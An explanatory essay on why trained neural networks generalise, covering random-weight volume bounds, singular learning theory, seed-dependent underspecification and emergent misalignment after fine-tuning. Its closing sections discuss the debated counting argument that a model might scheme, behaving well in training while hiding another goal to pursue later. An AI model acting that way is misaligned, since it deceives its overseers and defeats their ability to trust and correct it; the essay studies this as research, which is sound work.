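If $p = 2^{-1000}$, someone who refits by guess and check after every example should expect at most 693 mistakes in total, however long the sequence.

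The argument here requires only the target function to have a high prior weight, whereas the weighted bound described in the first section is useful only if the trained network itself has one. But a large network can compute an enormous number of functions, so it is not obvious why random weights should produce the target as often as once in $2^{1000}$ draws.

### How spare weights make the target likely

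*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses an example about computer code to explain why a typical fitting network might generalise. Suppose a string of a million random bits describes a function, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END". If a function's description takes 1,000 bits, including "END", then every string that starts with those bits computes that function, so its probability is at least $2^{-1000}$, however long the strings are. If the rules instead allowed only complete descriptions with nothing after "END", and each function had one description, every function would be equally likely. The number of training examples needed would then depend on the maximum description length, and could be about a thousand times as large.

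A neural network has similar redundancy. Suppose a small network, called the teacher, computes the target, and the network we sample has the same depth but is wider. Each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, we can copy the teacher's hidden units exactly and set the output weight of every other unit to zero. The input weights of those other units can then take any value. With $d_0$ inputs, $k$ hidden units in the teacher and $K$ in the larger network, this fixes $d_0k + K$ weights, so

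$$p \ge Q^{-(d_0 k + K)}.$$

With 100 inputs, 10 teacher units, 1,000 units in the larger network and 16 possible values per weight, this construction fixes 2,000 of the 101,000 weights. Each fixed weight takes four bits, so $p$ is at least $2^{-8000}$. About 111,000 examples are enough for a true error of 5%, whereas a bound based on all the weights would require about 5.6 million.

Spare units require more weights to be fixed in deeper networks, because each one could send a signal to every copied unit in the next layer, and all of those connections have to be zero. Between two layers of width 1,000, with a teacher of width 10, this fixes about 10,000 weights out of a million. Buzaglo and colleagues show that fewer values need to be fixed if each unit also has a scaling factor, as it does with batch normalisation. Setting a spare unit's factor and bias to zero switches it off, which reduces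 the number of fixed values to about 2,100.

For data with a small enough teacher, this result proves a version of the volume hypothesis, because the share of bad functions falls exponentially with the number of examples. The result does not directly cover gradient descent, which could in principle favour the few bad functions.

Nobody knows how small a teacher for real images could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how large a teacher with two-bit weights could be for their bound to match the actual test error on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, with an error of about 30%, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet-50, with an error of about 25%, it could have a twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 weights. They point out that failing to train such a network would not show that it doesn't exist, because narrow networks are much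 harder to train.

### Continuous weights

If weights can take any value in an interval, the probability of copying a teacher network exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang solve this for ReLU networks by letting each copied weight vary slightly around the teacher's value. They give the spare units strongly negative biases and tiny incoming weights from the copied units, so the spare units output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value.

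For a teacher of width $w$ and depth $d$ inside a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, this restricts about $wW$ weights in each of the $D$ layers. A deeper teacher also needs more accurate copies, because small errors can grow from layer to layer. The resulting error bound is

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The error here is the probability that the output on a new input differs from the target by more than a set tolerance.

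A teacher of width 10 and depth 3 in a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 gives a bound of $300{,}000/n$. The usual measure of a ReLU network's capacity, its VC dimension, is roughly the number of weights times the depth. The larger network has 10 million weights and depth 10, so a bound for the full class is roughly $100{,}000{,}000/n$.

However, the simplified formula leaves out constants and logarithms that matter. With weights between $-1$ and $1$, 100 inputs of size up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithmic factor can reach 83, whereas the simplified formula has only the teacher's depth, 3, in its place. The bound is then about 8.3 million$/n$, multiplied by a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. Even if that constant were 1, the bound would be uninformative until the training set had more than 8 million examples, nearly as many as the network has weights.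 The full-class bound has hidden factors too, so the theorem is better evidence about how the error scales than about how large it is.

The bound also grows with width. Widening the network from 1,000 to 10,000 units per layer raises the simplified figure from 300,000 to 3 million. The bound is only an upper limit, so the error itself need not rise. Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference to guess and check.

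### Fitting wrong labels

If some training labels are wrong, the target no longer fits the training data, so its prior probability does not give a lower limit on the solution volume. Madhow and Wang get around this by adding a part to the teacher that corrects its output in a narrow band around each wrongly labelled example. They do not assume that a random fitting network contains such a part. Its existence only shows that a fairly small network fits the data. With $m$ wrong labels, the bound becomes

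$$\frac{W(wD + m)\,d}{n},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. In the example, the new term is $3{,}000\,m/n$, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 3,000 is wrong.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, obtain a much stronger result for a more restricted kind of network. Its connection weights are 0 or 1, its units output 0 or 1, and the inputs are strings of bits. Suppose a share $r$ of the labels is flipped. Recording which ones takes about $nH(r)$ bits, where

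$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

They prove that a network can memorise the flips with about this many weights, so the solution volume is at least about $2^{-nH(r)}$ when $n$ is large. A function with error $e$ on the noisy labels fits all $n$ training examples with probability $(1-e)^n$. Functions with an error above $1 - 2^{-H(r)}$ therefore make up a vanishing share of those that fit.

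With 5% of labels flipped, this limit is 18%. If the flips are independent of the inputs, Harel and colleagues show that the error is close to $2r(1-r)$, or 9.5%. Five points of this are unavoidable, because the labels on new examples are noisy too. Measured against the correct labels, the random network is wrong on about 5% of new examples, which matches the share of wrong labels in its training data, so fitting the noise does only limited harm.

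### Why width can make guess and check fail

Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check can also fail completely at recovering a low-rank matrix by matrix factorisation. With two factors, each entry of the guessed matrix is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{ik}\,b_{kj},$$

where $K$ is the width. If $K$ were 1, the entries would be closely linked. In a 2-by-2 matrix with $M_{11}=1$, $M_{12}=2$ and $M_{21}=3$, the last entry would have to be 6. As $K$ grows, each entry becomes a sum of many random terms, and the entries approach independent normal variables. Measuring some of them then reveals nothing about the others.

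The theorem covers factorisations that are linear or use an antisymmetric function such as tanh, with weights scaled down as the width grows. As the width increases and the threshold on training loss stays fixed, the probability that guess and check also has a low loss on unmeasured directions approaches that of random weights chosen without the data. With normally distributed weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

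Gradient descent succeeds in some of the same cases. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for linear factorisations with two factors, where gradient descent recovers the matrix with a probability that approaches 1 as the width $K$ grows. The result relies on the bias toward low rank that small starting weights produce. The starting variance must be at most on the order of $K^{-13.5}$, or $10^{-27}$ at a width of 100, whereas guess and check draws weights of ordinary size. The comparison therefore shows an advantage only for gradient descent that starts from very small weights.

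Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because its largest singular value outgrows the rest. If each extra factor shrank the ratio of the second singular value to the first by 30%, the ratio would be below 0.001 after 20 factors. Alexander and colleagues prove that when the target has rank one, the probability that guess and check fails to recover it to within a multiple of the training threshold falls like $1/D$, where $D$ is the depth. Buzaglo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled diagonal linear networks for a target with one non-zero coefficient, although depth helped a lot only once it exceeded 3.

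Experiments on rank-one 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Guess and check improved with depth but got worse with width, until it was no better than ignoring the data. The same happened with leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover.

### How the theorems fit together

The theorems concern different networks, distributions over weights and kinds of data.

| Result | Network and random weights | Target and data | Conclusion for random fitting networks |
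|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Same depth as the teacher, weights from a finite set that includes zero | Two classes, correct labels, small teacher | The number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of weights |
| Harel and colleagues | Weights of 0 or 1, threshold units | Inputs made of bits, small teacher, flipped labels | Error stays between the noise level and chance |
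| Madhow and Wang | ReLU, weights uniform on a fixed interval | Small teacher accurate to within half the tolerance | The error bound is proportional to $wdWD/n$ |
| Alexander and colleagues, width | Linear or antisymmetric, weights scaled down with width | Fixed set of measurements | Falls to chance as width grows |
| Alexander and colleagues, depth | Linear, normal weights, product rescaled to norm 1 | Target of rank one and norm 1, measurements that roughly preserve the norms of low-rank matrices | Becomes perfect as depth grows |

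The failure at large width is consistent with the bound of Madhow and Wang. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the width grows, so $wdWD/n$ eventually exceeds 1 and the bound rules nothing out. The spare units also behave differently, because a factorisation has no biases to switch them off and each unit adds a little randomness to every entry.

The basic argument still holds for wide factorisations. As the width grows, $p$ approaches the probability that a matrix of independent normal entries is close to the target. But such a matrix is just as likely to be close to a full-rank target with the same norm, so the random weights no longer favour low rank. Alexander and colleagues also test only on directions perpendicular to all the measurements, while the basic argument concerns fresh examples from the same source.

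This also explains why very wide networks can generalise on photographs. Each column of the factorised matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular to one another, and a very wide network with an antisymmetric activation function and no biases has independent outputs on perpendicular inputs. Photographs are rarely perpendicular, so the label of one is evidence about the label of another. For example, the infinite-width formula that Mingard and colleagues used had a low test error on MNIST.

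### Volume in singular learning theory

Counting spare weights gives only a lower limit on volume. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how volume shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. The probability that random weights come within $t$ of the minimum loss is approximately

$$V(t) \approx c\,t^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{t}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number. The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, measures complexity, and a smaller $\lambda$ means more volume at low loss. If the loss curves upwards in every direction around a single minimum, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many different weights compute the same function.

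For two weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has $\lambda = 1$, and about 0.00008% of draws give a loss below $10^{-6}$. The loss $(w_1w_2)^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, has $\lambda = 1/2$, and about 0.8% of draws give a loss below $10^{-6}$, 10,000 times as many. At $(0,0)$ every second derivative of this loss is zero, so the ellipsoid formula that Wu, Zhu and E used would give an infinite volume.

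The earlier count of fixed weights gives an upper limit on $\lambda$. In the example with 101,000 weights, fixing 2,000 of them is enough to reproduce the teacher. With a smooth loss, $\lambda$ is therefore at most 1,000, compared with 50,500 for a model without redundancy.

The theory's main results concern Bayesian sampling, which draws weights with probability proportional to their prior probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the training loss. The negative logarithm of the total probability of a region is approximately

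$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is now the lowest loss in the region. Suppose one region has a loss that is 0.001 lower than another's but a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher. If nothing else differs, sampling favours the simpler region up to about 117,000 examples and the more accurate one after that. When the model can represent the source exactly, the expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/n$.

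One criticism is that these formulas describe a fixed network as the data set grows without limit. In that limit, $nL$ outweighs $\lambda\log n$, so every region with a higher true loss eventually becomes improbable, whatever its volume. But the puzzle of generalisation concerns networks with more weights than examples, where good and bad solutions both fit the data. The theory also leaves open which functions have a low $\lambda$. One could build a model in which thousands of weights have no effect when it computes some erratic function, and that function would then count as simple. Finally, gradient descent need not follow the Bayesian probabilities.

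### Why the target should be simple for the network

All the guarantees for random fitting networks assume that the target has a high prior probability, a small teacher or a low rank. Random labels don't meet this assumption. If the labels of $n$ images are coin flips, random weights reproduce them with an average probability of $p = 2^{-n}$. Then $\ln(1/p)$ is about $0.69n$, so the basic argument can only limit the true error to about 69%, which is worse than guessing. This is consistent with the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

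A target can be simple in one sense and still be hard for the network to learn. Madhow and Wang apply their bound to two kinds of function. With ten inputs, if the target is only known to have bounded first and second derivatives, halving the guaranteed average error takes about 2,000 times as much data. If the target is instead built from the network's own components, as an average of ReLU units with a limited total size, halving the guaranteed root-mean-square error takes about 12 times as much.

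Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that many accounts of generalisation do not explain why a preference for simple functions should lead to correct predictions. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a theorem links it to generalisation for any source of data. Recent accounts instead call an individual function simple because it has small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling such a function simple makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

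The basic argument proves that if the target has a high prior probability, most random networks that fit enough data will be accurate. The proof does not require the target to be simple. However, it does not show that real targets have a high prior probability, so it only partly explains why a typical fitting network might generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly point out that related bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible.

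They discuss three ways to justify the assumption. The first is that the world is simple. They find this hard to believe as a general claim, and it would be circular to use the success of machine learning as evidence for it, since the claim is meant to explain that success.

A second possibility is that people make data simple when they define categories and collect and standardise examples. This could apply to CIFAR-10, which has ten familiar classes, but it applies less well to internet text, which developers curate much less.

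The third approach is to look for structure in a particular domain. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have characteristic correlations and statistical patterns that repeat across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This claim is easier to test than one about the whole world, but an explanation that works for images may not apply to other data. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the inductive biases of ReLU networks are close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

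## Models with the same test error that behave differently

Test error is a single average over examples from one source, so most of a network's function can change without changing it much. Divide the inputs into kinds, and let $\pi_g$ be the share of examples of kind $g$ and $E_g$ the error on them. Then

$$E = \sum_g \pi_g E_g.$$

If a kind of input makes up 0.1% of the examples, getting all of them wrong instead of right adds only 0.1 points to the test error. That is less than the 0.15-point standard deviation between Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, so nobody would notice it in the score. But if people use the network where this kind makes up half the inputs, the same mistakes add 50 points to the error. For inputs that the source never produces, $\pi_g$ is zero and test error sets no limit on the error for them. The basic argument about typical fitting networks has the same limitation, because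 it guarantees accuracy only on fresh examples from the training source.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier.

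Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source. If the runs made mistakes independently, their accuracies could vary this much even if every run had the same true error. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on ordinary sentence pairs, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table shows accuracy on five types of sentence where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

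| Type of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Phrase with a preposition | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

Noise from a finite test cannot explain this variation. Even if the test had only 100 sentences of the first type, independent mistakes would give a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points, whereas the measured value is 17. So some of these models rely on the shortcut more than others.

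Accuracy over all five types together ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best model followed the shortcut about half the time, and the worst followed it almost always. But all 100 models failed on passives, and all did well where the shortcut gives the right answer. Performance was also reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many local minima that attract training equally. Some later evidence fits this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by whether low-loss paths connect them, and got essentially the same two groups as when they used success on these sentences. Whether runs differ also depends on the architecture. In an earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues describe, researchers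 trained 100 copies each of six kinds of network on data that fitted two rules. Some kinds learned the same rule in every run, while for others the rule varied between runs.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this from a more familiar problem, where the wrong rule scores best on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A model that uses the marks scores better on photographs of marked lesions, so every well-trained copy should learn to use them and fail in the same way when they are absent. When training is underspecified, a good rule scores as well as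 a bad one, and the random seed can determine which one the model learns.

The experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different seeds. It also used 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, fine-tuned from one pretrained starting point while varying the seed and the distribution of the new layer's starting weights. The stress tests were ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings, and distorted copies of the ImageNet test images. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

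| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On the 50,000 ordinary images, independent mistakes can account for the whole spread between runs. On the pixelated images, they could produce a spread of at most about 0.2 points for ResNet-50, a twelfth of the measured spread. The runs with the best ordinary accuracy were not reliably the best on distorted images, so choosing a model by test error would not have helped. More data and a larger model made BiT far more accurate on every test, but its runs still differed much more on some distortions than on ordinary images.

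D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in networks meant for clinics. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies with almost identical calibration on every familiar camera type had clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence was weaker for a model of skin conditions, because sampling noise explained most of the extra variation in accuracy within some skin types.

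For language, they also varied the pretraining seed, which McCoy and colleagues had held fixed. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS again varied widely and was almost unrelated to accuracy on MNLI. Judging by their figures, the pretraining seed accounted for roughly a sixth of the variance on HANS and over half on a test with spelling errors. These shares are rough because there were only five pretraining runs, but they show that differences from pretraining can survive fine-tuning.

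D'Amour and colleagues also measured reliance on gender stereotypes in a task where the model identifies whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. The correlation between a model's preferences and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. A model could therefore score well on the task without relying heavily on the stereotype.

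These models are old by current standards, but in the 2026 experiment described earlier, Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed had a similar effect in small language models.

### Equal pretraining loss, different later performance

Language models do not interpolate their training text, so it is less obvious what a training algorithm could be selecting. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) answer this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* for an idealised case where a model predicts each missing word with exactly the right probabilities. The loss is then at its irreducible minimum, which many settings of the weights reach. These settings make the same predictions on the text but can compute them differently, which can affect how well the model learns a later task.

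The earlier network with output $w_1w_2x$ shows how two models can compute the same function but respond very differently to the same further training. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give the output $x$. If we train both networks to output 2 when $x=1$, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-2)^2$ and a step size of 0.01, then after one step the first outputs 1.02 and the second outputs 2.00.

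Liu, Xie and colleagues generated artificial text from known rules, including a random grammar, so that they would know the minimum loss. They compared ordinary training with an adversarial version, which added a term meant to worsen performance on later tasks without raising the pretraining loss. They also built a look-up table whose internal signals were the correct probabilities. For the later tasks, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its internal signals to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

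| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table had the lowest possible pretraining loss and the worst results on both tasks. With ordinary training, accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Like the poisoned image classifiers, the adversarial model is a worse solution that ordinary training does not find.

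Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute the choice to gradient noise. Unlike at an interpolating solution, the noise continues at the minimum of a language model's loss, because the next word stays uncertain. Suppose a model gives one of two words the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w_1w_2})$, and that word is correct 73.1% of the time. Every pair of weights with $w_1w_2=1$ is then optimal. If $g$ is the slope of the loss on one example with respect to the product $w_1w_2$, a step of SGD gives

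$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \eta g w_2, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \eta g w_1,$$

which multiplies $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by exactly $1 - \eta^2g^2$. At the optimum $g$ averages zero, but $g^2$ averages $p(1-p)$, about 0.197. With $\eta = 0.1$, the difference between the squared weights therefore halves about every 350 steps. The weights drift towards $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, the flattest optima, while the predictions merely fluctuate around the right values.

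The general theorem has the same form. At the optimum, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. If the optima form a smooth connected surface, SGD with very small steps drifts along it in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian most quickly. Using batches of $B$ examples divides the drift per step by $B$. The experiments with artificial grammars used AdamW with batches of 4,096, which the theorem does not cover. Still, in a comparison at equal loss, the trace of the Hessian was more than twice as large for the adversarial model as for the ordinary one.

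The sharper network in the $w_1w_2$ example learned the new task faster, so a flatter solution is not always more useful. But for a simple language of matching brackets, Liu, Xie and colleagues prove that the flattest solution learns a useful feature, the running difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that fits the text with random features is sharp because its hidden units must cancel one another.

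*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the flatness explanation by varying batch size and learning rate in fine-tuning. An estimate of the Hessian's trace changed with these settings as the theory predicts, but among runs with equal loss it did not reliably indicate which would do better on other tasks. Training may therefore select flat solutions even if flatness is not what makes a model useful.

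Larger models with equal loss can still behave differently. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. In three of five groups, some models with a lower pretraining loss did worse after further training than others with a higher loss. Lower loss usually went with better results, but the weight decay that minimised pretraining loss did not always give the best results after further training.

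Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, propose that models with the same test error can behave differently depending on whether the minima for different sources of training text, such as code and mathematics, are close together. Their optimiser takes a short series of steps on batches from randomly chosen sources, then passes the total movement to a standard optimiser as if it were a gradient. This favours weights where the sources' gradients agree. In a 3-billion-weight model, pretraining loss was nearly unchanged, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved by 15%.

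Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the expected loss on a new task is

$$C_{\text{train}} + \frac{a\sigma^2}{K},$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the pretraining loss, $a$ is the curvature, $\sigma^2$ measures how far apart the sources' minima are, and $K$ is the number of sources. Bringing the minima together reduces the second term, but so does adding sources, so the theorem predicts little benefit when there are very many. The proof also assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training sources. The result is good evidence that optimisers can produce different models at nearly equal loss. It does not show how much two seeds of one optimiser would differ.

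### Seeds and misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Hidden differences between runs may appear in these answers, because the fine-tuning examples do not determine how the model should answer those questions.

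*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on good and bad advice in several fields and plotted three seeds for each version. The models misbehaved broadly after training on bad advice but not after training on the matching good advice. Three seeds are enough to show a large effect of the data, but not to rule out occasional exceptions. If one run in five turned out differently, a set of three runs would include no such run about half the time.

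Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach better-behaved solutions by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs where the one with the lower training loss also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest gap in behaviour between such runs was small and shrank as they added test questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. Runs with lower training loss usually misbehaved more, whatever the schedule.

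This suggests that the misbehaviour does not depend on the particular path training takes, at least for this model and data. But all the runs started from the same model and changed only a small set of added weights, and the experiment varied the schedule instead of testing many seeds. The starting model also has some influence. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards.

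### The counting argument about scheming

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about what this implies for a hypothetical danger called scheming. A scheming model would behave well in training because that serves some other goal, then pursue that goal once it could. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the argument that only a narrow range of goals would make a model value good behaviour for its own sake, whereas a model with almost any long-term goal could behave well as a strategy. On this argument, there are more ways to be a schemer, so without other information we should take the possibility seriously.

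Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}.$$

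Only about 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of the fitting functions on this list gets at least half of the new problems right. If training picked one at random, the network would have almost no chance of generalising, yet it did generalise. The poor minima that Huang and colleagues found near the path of SGD are also cited as evidence that networks can represent bad solutions.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating a die's six faces as equally likely is sensible, but treating every angle at which it might come to rest as equally likely would predict dice balanced on their corners. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

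The objection is valid against an argument that only counts functions. The main reply is based on the random sampling experiments, which showed that random weights produce some functions more often than others.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, answered that one should count the settings of the weights, or the programs they implement, instead of the functions. Such a count can favour generalisation, because simple functions leave more weights free. *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* popularised a version of this idea, in which training behaves roughly like guess and check. On this view, a network's success at addition is not evidence against counting.

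In a later discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are equivalent, because a program needs extra bits to specify the goal of being helpful. If those bits are left to chance, the program gets a random goal, and there are many more of those.

The prediction from this count depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose specifying the intended goal takes 30 bits, and behaving well for the sake of some other goal takes 50 bits of additional machinery for planning and deception. The intended solution then has a probability proportional to $2^{-30}$ and all the schemers together $2^{-50}$, about a million times less. If the model already has that machinery because its tasks require long-term planning, the schemers need no extra bits and are about a billion times more likely than the intended solution. Byrnes explicitly assumes that the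 model already has the machinery, since he is considering very capable systems. He accepts that deception also takes more computation, which counts against it, but thinks this may matter very little.

A reviewer of the essay doubted that such an argument is still a counting argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, an estimate near 0.6 for its bias is reliable even though almost every possible value is wrong, because the values are not equally likely. Another commenter replied that one can weight each possibility, and that under any plausible weighting most goals that score well in training are still not the ones people want. The reviewer fairly asked why the same argument would not rule out image classifiers and chatbots, which also had to generalise as people wanted. Counting network weights instead of functions removes the contradiction with ordinary generalisation, but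 it leaves the conclusion about goals dependent on an estimate of the network's inductive biases.

### Motives that training does not test

Carlsmith's own reply is that successful generalisation tells us little about motives. A network that has memorised its training set behaves differently on new examples from the same source, so test error exposes it. A schemer would pursue the same goal on both sets and give good answers on both. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

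$$\frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid \text{low error})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{low error})} = \frac{P(\text{low error} \mid \text{schemer})}{P(\text{low error} \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{other})}.$$

If both kinds of model would score equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the test result doesn't change the odds. Getting the same score from runs with more seeds doesn't change them either.

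Carlsmith admits that his argument is not rigorous. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give a substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant. If we then learn that he passed over a thousand cinemas to play golf, we know that counting the options failed to predict his choice once, but we still know little about his taste in food. To use the success of deep learning as evidence against scheming, one would have to identify the property that training prefers and show that schemers lack it. Belrose and Pope suggest some candidates. For example, training may prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, which would make a model that abruptly changes its behaviour on a subtle cue less likely.

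The BERT experiments give some support to each side. They confirm that models with similarly good test error can learn different rules, and Carlsmith's reply depends on this. But the runs differed in how far they relied on one simple shortcut, which does not resemble a random draw from all the functions that fit the training data. A shortcut in reading sentences also does not show that a model has a concealed goal.

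Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. When they placed the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels, it learned to seek the coin. The agent had learned an unintended goal when nothing in training distinguished it from the intended one, and a small amount of the right data corrected this. Byrnes responds that a capable schemer would also pass such levels, so the correction would not reveal its goal, though he grants that the game-playing agent was nowhere near capable of this.

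### Whether runs converge or depend on their path

In a 2022 talk on deceptive alignment, Hubinger asked how much one needs to know about the course of training to predict how the finished model will generalise. If training has low path dependence, it is enough to know the data, the architecture and a general bias, such as one towards simplicity. If it has high path dependence, early events matter, and two runs can end with the same training performance but different internal workings. The counting argument for scheming assumes low path dependence. Carlsmith points out that some other arguments for scheming do not, such as the worry that a model picks up a rough goal early and later learns to protect it.

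The BERT results look like high path dependence, and the close match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling looks like low path dependence. Both can be right, because a wide spread between seeds does not establish that the path matters. Random sampling has no path, yet its runs would differ if two kinds of solution each had a large share of the solution volume. If 70% of the fitting weights used a shortcut and 30% did not, then in about 42% of pairs of independent draws, one would use the shortcut and the other would not, even though every draw had low test error.

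Testing for path dependence requires changing the course of training and checking whether the mix of outcomes changes. The BERT models from five pretraining seeds come closer to such a test, because the effects of their different pretraining runs were still visible after identical fine-tuning. Changing the learning-rate schedule in the experiment on risky financial advice had no clear effect. Path dependence may well be strong for some behaviours and weak for others. The volume hypothesis was tested mainly on whether networks give the right labels, where test error can already distinguish good solutions from bad ones.
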